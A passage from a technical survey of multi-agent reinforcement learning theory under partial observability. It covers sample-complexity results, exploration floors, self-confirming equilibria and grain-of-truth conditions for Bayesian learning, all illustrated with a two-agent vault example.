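where C is a constant. This bound is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent grows with the logarithm of the size of the problem. In a polynomial the exponent would be fixed, and in the count of histories it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

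The factor γ⁻⁴ makes the bound very large when γ is small. Even if C is only 1, the first part of the bound is about 2.4 billion at γ = 1 for two hidden states, 30 steps, ε = 0.1, and two agents with two actions and two observations each. At γ = 0.1, it has more than 120,000 digits and is far larger than the number of histories. At that γ, it falls below the number of histories only in games of more than about 190,000 steps. The theorem therefore shows that the difficulty eventually grows more slowly than the number of histories, but it doesn't make the 55% light useful in a short game.

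### Short memories and separate dynamics

Jordan and Kamgarpour need no central algorithm or communication, and their bound doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents. They make several other assumptions instead.

The main assumption is that the dynamics are decoupled. Each agent has its own hidden state, and only its own actions affect that state and what it observes. The agents still affect each other's rewards, as when several devices try to transmit over the same radio channel. Decoupling excludes the vault, where the door opens only if both agents push. The rewards must also have a "potential", a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its state or action. A team with a common reward satisfies this automatically.

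They also assume "filter stability". Suppose two observers start with different beliefs about the hidden state and then see the same action and observation. The difference between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction ρ at every step. The distant past then hardly matters, which is why their agents can manage with a window of m steps. The resulting error in the value of a policy is at most

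4H² · (1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹

With 30 steps and ρ = 0.5, a window of 17 steps keeps the error below 0.1.

Filter stability is very different from the revealing conditions because it requires states that mix well and observations that are sufficiently *noisy*, as Jordan and Kamgarpour note. A state that resets at random half the time satisfies it with ρ = 0.5 even if the observations reveal nothing, because the agent has little worth remembering. The combination lock violates it because an early mistake matters until the end.

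The agents still need to cover the windows, which requires two assumptions. First, every observation must have a probability of at least β in every state, so that no window is impossible. Each agent also sometimes acts at random so that it tries every action. Second, the agents' policies must visit the windows that a best response would visit. The constant κ measures how far they fall short, using the largest ratio between how often the best response visits a window and how often the agent's next policy does. Jordan and Kamgarpour reject the simpler assumption of a lower bound on visits to *every* window because that bound would have to shrink exponentially as m grows.

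κ is a kind of average over the whole learning process, so a few bad iterations do little harm. If the ratio is 2 in one iteration and 100 in another with the same step size, κ only has to be about 3.9.

The number of samples is again quasi-polynomial, provided that κ isn't too large, but it is still enormous. With two actions, β = 0.45, ε = 0.1 and a window of 17 steps, the factor (A / (βε))²ᵐ is about 10⁵⁶, where A is now the number of actions of a single agent. The theorem also guarantees only that *some* joint policy among those the agents play is an ε-Nash equilibrium, without identifying which one.

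*Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Yang and Doan, 2026) combines shared information with short memories by letting each agent compress what it knows into a finite memory. The average distance from equilibrium shrinks with the square root of the number of updates until only the error from the compression is left. But Yang and Doan assume that every combination of memory contents and current observation has at least some fixed positive probability under every possible policy. This can't hold if the memory starts empty and records recent actions, because an agent that almost never takes an action almost never has that action in its memory. It can hold if each run starts with randomly chosen memory contents. They also assume that the agents know exactly how much better each action is than their current policy, so their theorem bounds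 the error in terms of updates and gives no sample complexity.

### Checking the conditions from experience

An agent usually can't confirm from its own data that its observations are revealing. For example, the original combination lock has no light and isn't revealing at all. A second lock has a light that would turn green in the on-track state, but this lock is broken, so any first action puts the agent off track and no sequence opens it. The broken lock is perfectly revealing from the second step on. Yet the agent sees only blanks and rewards of 0 in both locks until it happens to enter the sequence that opens the original.

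This matters because the algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs α as an input and considers only models that satisfy the condition. If it were run on the original lock, the broken lock would fit its data perfectly. After far fewer than a billion episodes, it would almost certainly accept a policy with value 0 as near-optimal, although the best policy has value 1. The same problem affects γ. With several agents, a lone agent can't even estimate the joint observation matrix for the states it visits, because it sees only its own part of each joint observation.

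An engineer may be able to check the condition in another way, for example by putting a robot in known positions and measuring how often its sensor is right. That requires access to the hidden state during the test, which the robot doesn't have.

Information sharing is easier to check, because an agent can see whether messages arrive and how late they are. But it generally can't tell whether a message is accurate or complete unless its own observations overlap with the sender's.

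Some of Jordan and Kamgarpour's assumptions are easier for an agent to enforce or test than others. An agent can enforce the minimum observation probability β by adding random errors to its own observations, but it loses some information. It might detect a violation of decoupled dynamics if the same recent history starts to lead to different observations after the others have changed their policies. Such a shift isn't conclusive, because the agent's own older history could also cause it. If there is no shift, the others may not have changed their policies enough to produce one. Filter stability concerns beliefs about hidden states after every possible history, including those the agent has never experienced. To calculate κ, the agent would need to know how often its best response visits each window, but it is still trying to find that best response. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave identifying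 games with small κ to future work.

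## When other agents decide what can be explored

In a game, the next state depends on the joint action, so which states an agent can reach depends on the joint policy. The vault is reachable in He and Parker's sense because the door opens whenever both agents push. But if B always waits, A never gets in, however often it pushes.

The reachability constant of the game is 1, since some joint policy always opens the door. If B's habit counts as part of A's environment, as before, A's own constant is only q, the probability that B pushes. B determines q and can change it at any time. If q is zero, A can't tell B's refusal to push from a door that is welded shut.

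Even agents that want to cooperate face a very large number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations in every state. Collecting 185 samples of each combination in a single state takes 1.8 billion rounds. If the agents choose at random, trying every combination at least once takes about 163 million rounds on average.

An agent that only wants to know how its own five actions perform against the others' current behaviour must estimate five averages, which takes 925 rounds at 185 samples each. But these averages may no longer be right once the others change their policies. Some algorithms avoid this problem by having every player learn from its own actions in a prescribed way. D'Andrea and Light cite V-learning, which finds correlated equilibria in games with visible states and needs a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of joint actions.

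### One controller for everyone

The simplest way to ensure coverage is to let one algorithm choose every agent's actions during learning. He and Parker do this, as do Liu and colleagues when they compute equilibria. In the vault, a central controller can make both agents push 185 times.

Additional agents speed up exploration if each has its own copy of the environment. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, study the limits of this speedup. Like the single agent of Jin and colleagues, their agents explore without rewards and have to be ready for any reward function. In each phase of learning, a central algorithm gives every agent a policy to run for one episode of H steps, then pools the records and plans the next phase.

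With H phases, it is enough to have about

S⁶H⁶A / ε²

agents, apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions of a single agent. The algorithm learns the transitions at one step of the episode in each phase. It uses its estimates for the earlier steps to compute, for each state, the policy most likely to reach it at the current step. It then drops states that are too hard to reach and sends each agent to try a randomly chosen action in one of the others.

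If there are fewer phases, say ρ, the number of agents must be at least of the order of

A^(H/ρ) / ρ

A combination lock with visible states shows why. An agent that knows the first ten correct actions can go straight to the eleventh step, but it has to guess every action after that. With H/ρ steps to learn per phase, there are A^(H/ρ) possible sequences. The table gives the lower bound for two actions and 30 steps, without its constant.

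| Phases | Agents needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 billion |
| 2 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 341 |
| 5 | 13 |

Barnea and colleagues conclude that the number of phases must be proportional to H if the number of agents is to stay polynomial. Their lower bound is slightly weaker. With two actions and H / log₂H phases, it requires only about log₂H agents, so it leaves open whether fewer phases, by a logarithmic factor, might be enough. The upper bound is also very large for small problems. For ten states, two actions, 30 steps and ε = 0.1, it gives 146 quadrillion agents per phase, far more than the lower bound requires even for a single phase. The result shows how the difficulty grows for long episodes, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many agents to use.

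It also doesn't apply to the vault, because agents in separate copies can't open a door together.

### A minimum probability for every action

Without a controller, a theorem can require every player to keep trying all its actions. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) do this in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* for games in which each player observes only the states, its own actions and its own costs. A player with Aᵢ actions takes each of them with probability at least ζ/Aᵢ in every state, where ζ is a small positive number. This minimum probability is the player's exploration floor.

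A game is (κ, ζ)-reachable if, whenever all players keep their floors,

Pr(the state at step h is s) ≥ κ

for every step h and every state s that can belong to that step. The policies in this definition may depend only on the current state and step. The constant κ plays the role of a reachability constant, but it has to hold for every joint policy that respects the floors, whereas He and Parker need only one suitable joint policy for each state-action pair.

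The learning algorithm divides play into blocks of many episodes. During a block, all players keep their policies fixed and record the cost of each action they take. In each episode, a player takes any given action in any given state with probability at least κζ/Aᵢ, so a long enough block gives it accurate averages. The player then shifts its policy towards actions with lower average costs, but keeps every action's probability at or above the floor. With high probability, the policies played over all blocks together form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player could have lowered its average cost per episode by more than ε if it had used some other policy throughout.

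In the theorem, ζ is ε/(8H²), which is 1/320 if the vault is a two-step game and ε = 0.1. Each agent then has to push with probability at least 1/640, so both push together with probability at least one in 409,600. At that rate, 185 visits to the vault take about 76 million episodes. If ten agents with five actions each had to push together, the minimum probability would be about one in 10³². The condition κ > 0 holds in that game too, so it can be met even when the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players.

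The condition also depends on every player. Suppose B drops its floor and always waits. The game is still (κ, ζ)-reachable, because the definition covers only policies that respect the floors. But the probability of entering the vault is now zero, so A still gives up reward to explore and gets no data about the vault. The theorem no longer applies to either player.

A can detect this by pushing every time, because if B kept its floor, the door would have only a 5% chance of staying shut for 1,916 pushes in a row. But detecting it doesn't open the door, and B may have a reason to drop the floor. The analysis by Yorulmaz and colleagues allows for a loss of up to ε/4 per episode from keeping a floor. B can avoid its own loss by dropping the floor, but A then loses its only route to the vault.

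The problem is hard even with good coverage. The number of blocks grows as (1/ε)^(H + 1/3), so with ε = 0.1 each additional step multiplies it by at least ten. For discounted games, where distant steps matter little, the growth is slower but still faster than polynomial. Assuming a conjecture about how hard equilibria are to compute, Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find such an equilibrium to high accuracy as a mixture of polynomially many joint policies. This holds even for a central algorithm that knows the whole game.

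### Exploration schedules

Players can also explore a lot at first and less later. In the first algorithm of D'Andrea and Light, play continues without restarts, and at time t every player chooses a uniformly random action with probability εₜ and otherwise follows the policy it has learned. All players use the same schedule, for example

εₜ = 1 / ln(e + t)

The only condition on the game is that uniformly random play by everyone could lead from any state to any other. The algorithm doesn't need a fixed κ, because the proof uses this condition and the schedule to derive how often each state-action pair occurs.

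After a million steps, εₜ is about 0.072. If both agents have learned to wait at the vault, each still pushes 3.6% of the time, and they push together about once in 763 rounds. With ten agents and five actions each, a particular joint action that requires every agent to depart from its learned choice would occur about once in 2.5 quintillion rounds.

This explains why the guarantee weakens so quickly as players are added. For a schedule that shrinks like a power of t, D'Andrea and Light bound the average gain that players could still make by switching to a fixed action in a state. The bound shrinks like T^(−r) after T steps, for any positive r below

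1 / (2N(d + 1) + 4)

where N is the number of players and d the largest number of transitions that the players may need to get from one state to another. To reach a given state and try a given joint action there, all N players may have to explore at the same moment up to d + 1 times in a row. With two players and d = 1, the limit on r is 1/12, so halving the bound takes more than 4,096 times as many steps. With ten players it is 1/44, and halving the bound takes more than 17 trillion times as many.

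Players can avoid these coincidences by agreeing beforehand what to do together. D'Andrea and Light allow this in a separate theorem, which shows that each equilibrium of the kind they study has some learning algorithms that lead to it. The learners can agree in advance on policies to follow, states to reach and joint actions to use while they collect data. During play, each still sees only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs.

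If A and B agree to push together for the first 185 rounds, A gets all the visits it needs, whereas random exploration at the rate above would take about 141,000 rounds. Ten agents could likewise go through all their joint actions in 9.8 million rounds instead of 163 million. The players need to know the list of joint actions to make such a plan, and they have to follow the plan. If B agrees to push and then waits, A is no better off than when B drops its exploration floor.

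### Opponents who learn together

Opponents seem unlikely to keep to an agreement. In *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026) study a game with chance events in which two players, Max and Min, take turns. Max wants the game to eventually reach a target state, and Min wants to prevent that. The players start without knowing the transition probabilities and have to find near-optimal strategies by playing.

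Asadi and colleagues show that this is impossible if the players work against each other while they learn. Suppose Min moves first and has an action that leads straight to the target. If Min chooses it in every practice game, Max always wins but never sees the rest of the game. An optimal Min would never choose that action in a game that counts, so Max has learned nothing useful.

The players therefore have to explore together, but they don't have to share what they find. In the model of Asadi and colleagues, a player sees the current state only when it is that player's turn, and never sees the other's actions. Both learn whose turn it is and when play has reached the target. Their learning algorithms are different and don't communicate, although the paper designs them as a pair. Together the players do the following:

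1. They cut the game off after a fixed number of steps and treat each combination of state and step as a separate decision.
2. They work backwards from the last step. At each decision, the player whose turn it is tries its actions repeatedly until it has found a nearly best one.
3. They keep the strategies that led to earlier discoveries so that they can get back to those states.
4. They treat combinations they haven't explored as temporary targets, which gives both players a reason to visit them.

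In the last step, Min helps reach places that it may later want to avoid. If Min takes the shortcut to the target instead, the guarantee fails.

With probability at least 1 − p, both players end up with strategies within ε of the best they could guarantee. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/p, and the expected conditional distance, which is the average time play takes to reach the target when it does reach it. The players must know this distance beforehand. An assumption like this is necessary even for a single agent, because otherwise the target might be arbitrarily many steps away and no fixed number of samples would be enough. Earlier work on these games assumed that both players saw the same information and ran the same algorithm, and it gave no bound on the number of samples.

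### Guarantees against obstruction

An agent that can't rely on anyone's cooperation needs a different goal. Liu and colleagues stop trying to compute an equilibrium when they control only one player, because poor play by the others may keep the learner from exploring enough of the game. They compare the learner's reward with its safety value, which is the most it could guarantee itself if all the others did their best to hurt it:

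max over π₁ of [ min over π₋₁ of V₁(π₁, π₋₁) ]

With enough information about past games, a learner can approach this value even if the others obstruct its exploration. The learner in question is the one described earlier that can watch replays after each episode. From its list of models that fit the records, it chooses the model and policy with the highest safety value. Let P be the reward that this model predicts for the policies everyone actually played. With high probability the true model is on the list, and then

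safety value − actual reward ≤ P − actual reward

The inequality holds because the chosen model has at least as high a safety value as the true one, and the actual opponents can't do more damage in that model than the worst possible opponents. The learner therefore falls short of its safety value only if the model's prediction was too high for the policies everyone played. As in the central algorithm, the records eventually rule out such models. Parts of the game that the opponents keep the learner from seeing don't affect this argument.

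The learner doesn't need to know the opponents' policies to compare models. The probability of a complete record is the probability of the observations given the actions, multiplied by the probability that the players chose those actions. The second factor is the same for every model, so it cancels.

The learner needs the replays, because without them it may face the hidden combination lock described earlier. Even with replays, the result doesn't extend in general to games in which the players need two consecutive observations to distinguish the hidden states. A central controller can try joint actions to get informative observations, but a lone learner chooses only its own part of each joint action.

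The safety value can also be a very modest goal. In the vault it is 0.4 in both worlds, because B could always wait. A achieves it from the first round by never pushing, even if B always pushes in the good world and A could earn 0.8.

A more ambitious standard is the best fixed policy against what the opponents actually did, and the learner's shortfall from it is called external regret. A can keep its average external regret low in the vault, where each episode is a single choice. In games with several steps, however, this regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, as noted earlier.

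### Opponents who adapt

External regret also takes the opponents' behaviour as given, which makes little sense if they respond to the learner. Suppose the world is good, A always waits, and B copies A, pushing in each round with the probability that A used in the round before. B then always waits too. Pushing while B waited would have earned A nothing, so A's external regret is zero. But if A had committed to pushing, B would have followed, and A would have earned 0.8.

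Policy regret takes B's response into account by comparing A with the best fixed policy, assuming that B had responded to *that* policy. The table gives A's shortfall per round on each standard.

| Standard | What A is compared with | Shortfall if A always waits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety value | The most A can guarantee against any B | 0 |
| External regret | The best fixed policy against what B did | 0 |
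| Policy regret | The best fixed policy, with B responding to it | 0.4 |

Small experiments don't help A much here. If A pushes with a fixed probability x and B copies it, A earns

0.4 · (1 − x) + 0.8 · x²

on average. This falls from 0.4 at x = 0 to 0.35 at x = 0.25, and it doesn't exceed 0.4 until x is above 0.5. An agent that increases x a little at a time and keeps only the changes that pay will go back to waiting. To find out what B can offer, A has to change its policy a lot and stay with it until B has responded.

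*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) builds an algorithm on this idea for partially observed stochastic games with one learner and one opponent. The opponent's policy may depend on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. For example, m = 2 if B copies what A did in the previous round. The limit on memory is necessary because an opponent that never forgets can trap the learner. If B pays A forever or never depending on A's first choice, A is in the same position as with the red and green buttons.

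Like the algorithms of Liu and colleagues, this one keeps a list of models that fit its records, but each model also describes how the opponent responds to the learner's policies. Learning then takes place in epochs:

1. The learner chooses the policy and model with the highest predicted reward.
2. It plays this policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent has time to settle into its response.
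3. It continues with the same policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes in successive epochs, and records what happens.
4. If the records fit the chosen model much worse than the best alternative, it ends the epoch early and chooses again.

Each policy change uses up episodes because it requires a new settling-in period. In a million episodes, at most about 20 epochs can run to their full length, and with m = 10 their settling-in periods take up 180 episodes in total. Ending epochs early adds some policy changes, but Arora proves that without early endings the learner could stay with a bad policy for a constant fraction of all its episodes.

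With high probability, the total policy regret after T episodes is at most of the order of

H · √( H · β · D · T )

plus a smaller term for the settling-in periods, and apart from logarithmic factors. Here β depends on how many models the learner has to consider and how strictly it tests them. D measures how long the game could go on surprising a learner that had predicted the results of all its earlier policies accurately. Halving the average regret per episode takes roughly four times as many episodes. Arora also proves that no algorithm can do better than about √(D · T) in general, even if the learner sees the state and the opponent has only one action. The two bounds match in T and D but not in the other quantities.

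The assumptions are strong. A small change in the learner's policy must cause only a small change in the opponent's. This holds if B copies A, but not if B pushes only when A pushes more than 90% of the time. The learner's *own* observations over a short window must also reveal any relevant difference between candidate environments, including differences in what the opponent sees. This is stricter than Liu and colleagues' condition, which concerns all players' observations together, and it excludes their hidden combination lock. The bound on D also grows with the length of the window. With four hidden states and two actions and two observations per player, the main part of the bound rises from 256 per step of the episode for a window of one observation to 4,096 for a window of three.

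Finally, Arora requires every candidate model to give each possible series of observations at least a minimum probability. A model in which B never pushes violates this, so the learner has to approximate it with one in which B pushes very rarely. This requirement is much weaker than assuming that the learner will visit the vault. If B hardly ever pushes whatever A does, the best fixed policy is to wait, and A can have low policy regret without finding out what is in the vault.

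## What agents settle on when part of the game is never seen

An agent that stops exploring keeps whatever beliefs it has about the parts of the game it no longer visits. If those beliefs are wrong, it may never see evidence against them, and it can settle into a routine that it would drop if its beliefs were correct.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Suppose the world is good and A knows it. B always pushes, but A believes that B pushes with probability 0.3, independently in each round. A therefore expects pushing to earn 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a round, so it waits and earns 0.4. A doesn't see B's action when it waits, so it never observes anything that contradicts its belief, and it waits forever.

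Levine and Fudenberg (1993) name such outcomes in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct along the path of play (everything that actually happens) but may be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else.

B in fact pushes every time, so A would gain 0.4 a round by switching to Push. The outcome is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, or even an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε below 0.4.

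| A's action | B's action | A's belief about B | Self-confirming? | Nash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Push | Always pushes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait | Wait | Never pushes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait | Push | Pushes with probability 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Push | Wait | Always pushes | No, because A sees the door stay shut | No |

Whether a false belief can last depends on what the player sees. If A saw B's action after every round, it would soon notice that B pushes far more than 30% of the time. But A could see every action and still keep its false belief if B moved second and acted only when A pushed at the door. As long as A waited, B would not act, and A would have nothing to observe.

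Whether A explores also depends on the exact form of its belief. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B always pushes and a 70% chance that it never does. The expected reward from pushing is still 0.24, but a single push would now show A which kind of agent B is. That push lowers A's expected reward by 0.16 in the current round, and with probability 0.3 it raises A's reward by 0.4 in every later round. With a discount factor of γ, the expected gain from later rounds is 0.12 × γ / (1 − γ), which is more than 0.16 if γ is above 4/7, so a sufficiently patient A pushes. But an A that is certain B pushes at random 30% of the time expects to learn nothing from a push, so it waits however patient it is.

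Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untested behaviour "superstitions" and also find them in economic policy. The Lucas critique is that governments should not predict the effects of a new policy from data collected under an old one, because the new policy may change how people behave. Players who experiment too little may never escape a bad self-confirming equilibrium.

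Knowing the other players' payoffs can rule out some superstitions. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, develop a stricter version of the equilibrium for players who have this information. Suppose B moves second and earns 0.1 whenever the door opens. If A knows this and expects B to act in its own interest, A can infer that B will push. In the original vault example, B gains nothing from either action, so knowing B's payoffs doesn't help A.

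### False beliefs about one's own payoff

A can also be wrong about the vault even when it is right about B. Suppose A knows that B always pushes but gives the good world a probability of only 0.25. Pushing then looks worth 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275, so A waits, and if the world is good it loses 0.4 a round. To correct this mistake, A would have to visit the vault, since watching B would only confirm what A already knows.

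In *Subjective Games and Equilibria*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) extend the idea of equilibrium to players who lack objective knowledge of the game. Each player has its own assessment of the game and of the other players. In a subjective equilibrium, every player does as well as it can according to its own assessment, and its observations match what it expected. Kalai and Lehrer show that players who maximise their expected reward under their own assessments converge to a subjective equilibrium if they play repeatedly.

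In one of their examples, a single player repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The vault is a problem of this kind if B always pushes. Suppose A starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely and cares only about the current round. Pushing looks worth 0.45, so A pushes. Even in the good world, this first visit has a 20% chance of yielding nothing. If it does, A's probability for the good world falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. Pushing now looks worth only 0.23, and A never pushes again. A sees every reward it receives and starts with a reasonable prior, but a single unlucky visit leaves it permanently with a false belief about its own payoffs.

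### When learning leads to Nash play

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which players reach something close to a Nash equilibrium without deliberately exploring. The players repeat the same game forever. In the restatement by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the theorem has these premises:

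1. Each player knows its own payoff for every joint action. It doesn't need to know anyone else's payoffs.
2. Each player sees everyone's actions after every round.
3. Each player has beliefs about every opponent's strategy, which it updates by Bayes' rule, and it always plays a best response to them.
4. Those beliefs rule out nothing that can really happen. Any event that has a positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has one under each player's beliefs.

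The fourth premise holds if every player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to how the other players actually behave. Under the premises, for any ε > 0, there is almost surely a time after which play is within ε of how some ε-Nash equilibrium would continue.

Even a small prior probability on the truth can be enough for an agent to learn how another behaves. Suppose A knows that the world is good and now sees B's action in every round. A's prior gives 99% to the hypothesis that B pushes at random 30% of the time and 1% to the truth, which is that B always pushes. Each push that A sees multiplies the odds of the true hypothesis by 1/0.3. A expects B to push next with probability 0.49 after three rounds and 0.69 after four, so after the fourth round A starts to push.

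There is also a general limit on how often A can be wrong. If its prior gives B's true strategy a weight of w, the expected number of rounds in which A misjudges the probability of B's next action by more than d is at most

ln(1/w) / (2d²)

For w = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the limit is 230 rounds. There is a limit because A always assigns B's actual sequence of actions at least w times its true probability, which bounds how much those actions can surprise A in total. The formula doesn't show when the wrong predictions occur.

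The theorem doesn't need full coverage because its first two premises assume that A already has the information it would otherwise have to get by exploring. A knows its payoff for every joint action, and it sees B's action whatever A does itself. If A is unsure about its payoffs, the first premise doesn't hold, and A can go wrong even with a perfect view of B, as the example with the unlucky visit shows.

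#### What the theorem predicts

The theorem covers only the path of play. Suppose B waits in the first round and afterwards copies what A did in the round before. A's prior gives 99% to a B that always waits and 1% to a B that copies. Pushing in the first round would lose A 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance that B is a copier is worth at most 0.01 × 0.4 × 9 = 0.036 to A. So A waits, B waits too, and A's beliefs never change, even though A could have earned 0.8 in almost every round by pushing.

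All four premises hold in this example, and so does the conclusion. Both players would also wait forever in a different Nash equilibrium, where B never pushes whatever A does. More generally, Kalai and Lehrer (1991) show in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* that when players see each other's actions, play at a subjective equilibrium is close to Nash play. Because everyone can see who departed from the expected play, there is an equilibrium that looks the same from outside, in which the others respond to each departure just as the departing player believed they would. "Nash play" here refers to what an observer would see, and the players' actual strategies may not be best responses to each other.

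The game also has to continue forever. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that in games with a long but finite number of rounds, the same condition on beliefs doesn't imply approximate Nash play. If w is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit on wrong predictions allows A to misjudge B by more than 0.1 in about 11,500 rounds, so a game of 1,000 rounds could end before A's predictions become accurate.

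### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

The fourth premise has drawn the most criticism. Each player's beliefs have to allow for strategies that the others choose in response to their own beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy on a list cooperates until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The list has one such policy for each t, and one that never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the policies on this list, its best response is also on the list. Two players with such beliefs therefore have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

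If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last action, the list no longer contains the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it. Adding those responses may not solve the problem, because beliefs about the longer list may have best responses that it lacks. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it predicts.

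The economist John Nachbar proved that in many games no class of strategies can avoid the problem without giving up something that seems natural. His results, as Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, cover repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the alternatives and a player gains from knowing the opponent's action in advance. No class of strategies for such a game can meet all these conditions:

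- The players learn to predict each other's actions.
- The class contains simple variations of its own strategies, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- For every strategy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

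Matching pennies shows why these conditions conflict. Two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both follow deterministic strategies and have learned to predict each other perfectly. One of them can foresee losing the next round and should switch, but switching makes the other player's prediction wrong. Accurate prediction and optimal play can't both last unless the players randomise.

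Nachbar's results make it harder to say which players Kalai and Lehrer's theorem describes, though they don't contradict it. Sandroni and Werlang call the theorem's condition on beliefs a "coordination assumption". If players have to coordinate their beliefs before the game starts, the theorem leaves part of their later coordination unexplained. But Sandroni (2000) showed that the condition doesn't exclude any observable behaviour that approaches Nash equilibrium in the long run. It remains difficult to find beliefs that meet the condition without tailoring them to the opponents.

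### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved this problem for a very large class of policies. They use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that programs can ask about each other's behaviour. With two actions, one can build the class as follows:

1. List all programs that read a history and choose an action, including programs that toss coins.
2. Allow every program to ask the oracle whether a given program, after a given history, chooses Push with a probability above p.
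3. Require the oracle to answer correctly if the true probability is above or below p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.
4. If a program might run forever without choosing an action, let the oracle decide how to divide the missing probability between the actions.

The class consists of all the policies that these programs then produce, and it includes every policy that an ordinary computer could carry out.

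The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will push with probability above 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never push, and if it always answered no, the program would always push, so either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program pushes with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the rules allow either answer.

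An agent can hold a prior over the whole class, because the programs form a list. It can also find a best response with the oracle's help. To choose between Push and Wait, it writes a program that outputs "Push" with probability

(value of Push − value of Wait + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is above 1/2. For values of 0.8 and 0.4 it is 0.7, so the oracle says yes and the agent pushes. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. The agent's best response is therefore the output of a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class.

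Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the class because the class doesn't meet his third condition. In round t, one policy in the class looks up the t-th program on the list and does the opposite of what that program is likely to do. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore has some round in which it takes an action that this policy never takes in that round.

Foster and Young, who devised regret testing, had also objected that rational players randomise only if their actions have exactly equal values, and that tiny random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly destroy such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class cannot include changes by arbitrary real numbers, since it contains only as many policies as there are programs. They add that the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value because it is free to complete programs that never finish. This answers the objection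 within the theory, but players without an oracle would need another source of exact ties.

The 2016 paper treated Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result as an immediate consequence. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the necessary class of policies, and they do both. In any computable repeated game that the players know, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over this class eventually play close to an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise to maximise its expected reward.

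### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players who play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two rounds out of three and player 2 wins one. Either could win every round, player 1 by always showing heads and player 2 by repeating tails, tails, heads.

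They keep to their routines because each has a "dogmatic" prior, which gives a high probability to an environment where any departure from the routine leads to zero reward forever. Suppose player 2 gives this "hell" a probability of 3/4. Departing from its routine is then worth at most 1/4 of the maximum reward. Staying is worth about 1/3 if player 2 is patient, so it stays. It therefore never tests its belief in hell, and the probability it gives to hell never falls, even though its prior also gives positive probability to the true environment.

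Kalai and Lehrer's first premise excludes such priors, because a player that knows its payoff for every joint action knows that no action leads to hell.

#### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues therefore replace the Bayesian players with agents that use Thompson sampling, the random-draw method described earlier. Each agent follows the best policy for the environment it has drawn until the remaining rewards carry only a small fraction of the total weight, then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a fraction of a tenth, that takes 22 steps. The fraction has to shrink towards zero over time, so the time between draws grows.

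If player 2 in the example assigns probability 3/4 to hell and 1/4 to the truth, each draw has a 1/4 chance of being the truth, in which case player 2 departs from its routine. The chance that it hasn't departed after ten draws is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Once it has departed and survived, it knows that its belief in hell was wrong. The same method would also help an A that thinks there is a 30% chance that B always pushes and a 70% chance that B never does. It wouldn't help an A that is certain B pushes at random 30% of the time, because that A has no other possibility to draw.

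The convergence theorem assumes that every agent's policy belongs to the class and is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero in every environment the class allows. Then, for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent is playing an ε-best response goes to 1. For each agent, the proof treats the game and all the other agents as a single environment. That environment is computable with the oracle, so single-agent results apply to each agent. Thompson sampling meets the requirements under mild conditions on the prior, and the agents don't have to know at the start that the others exist.

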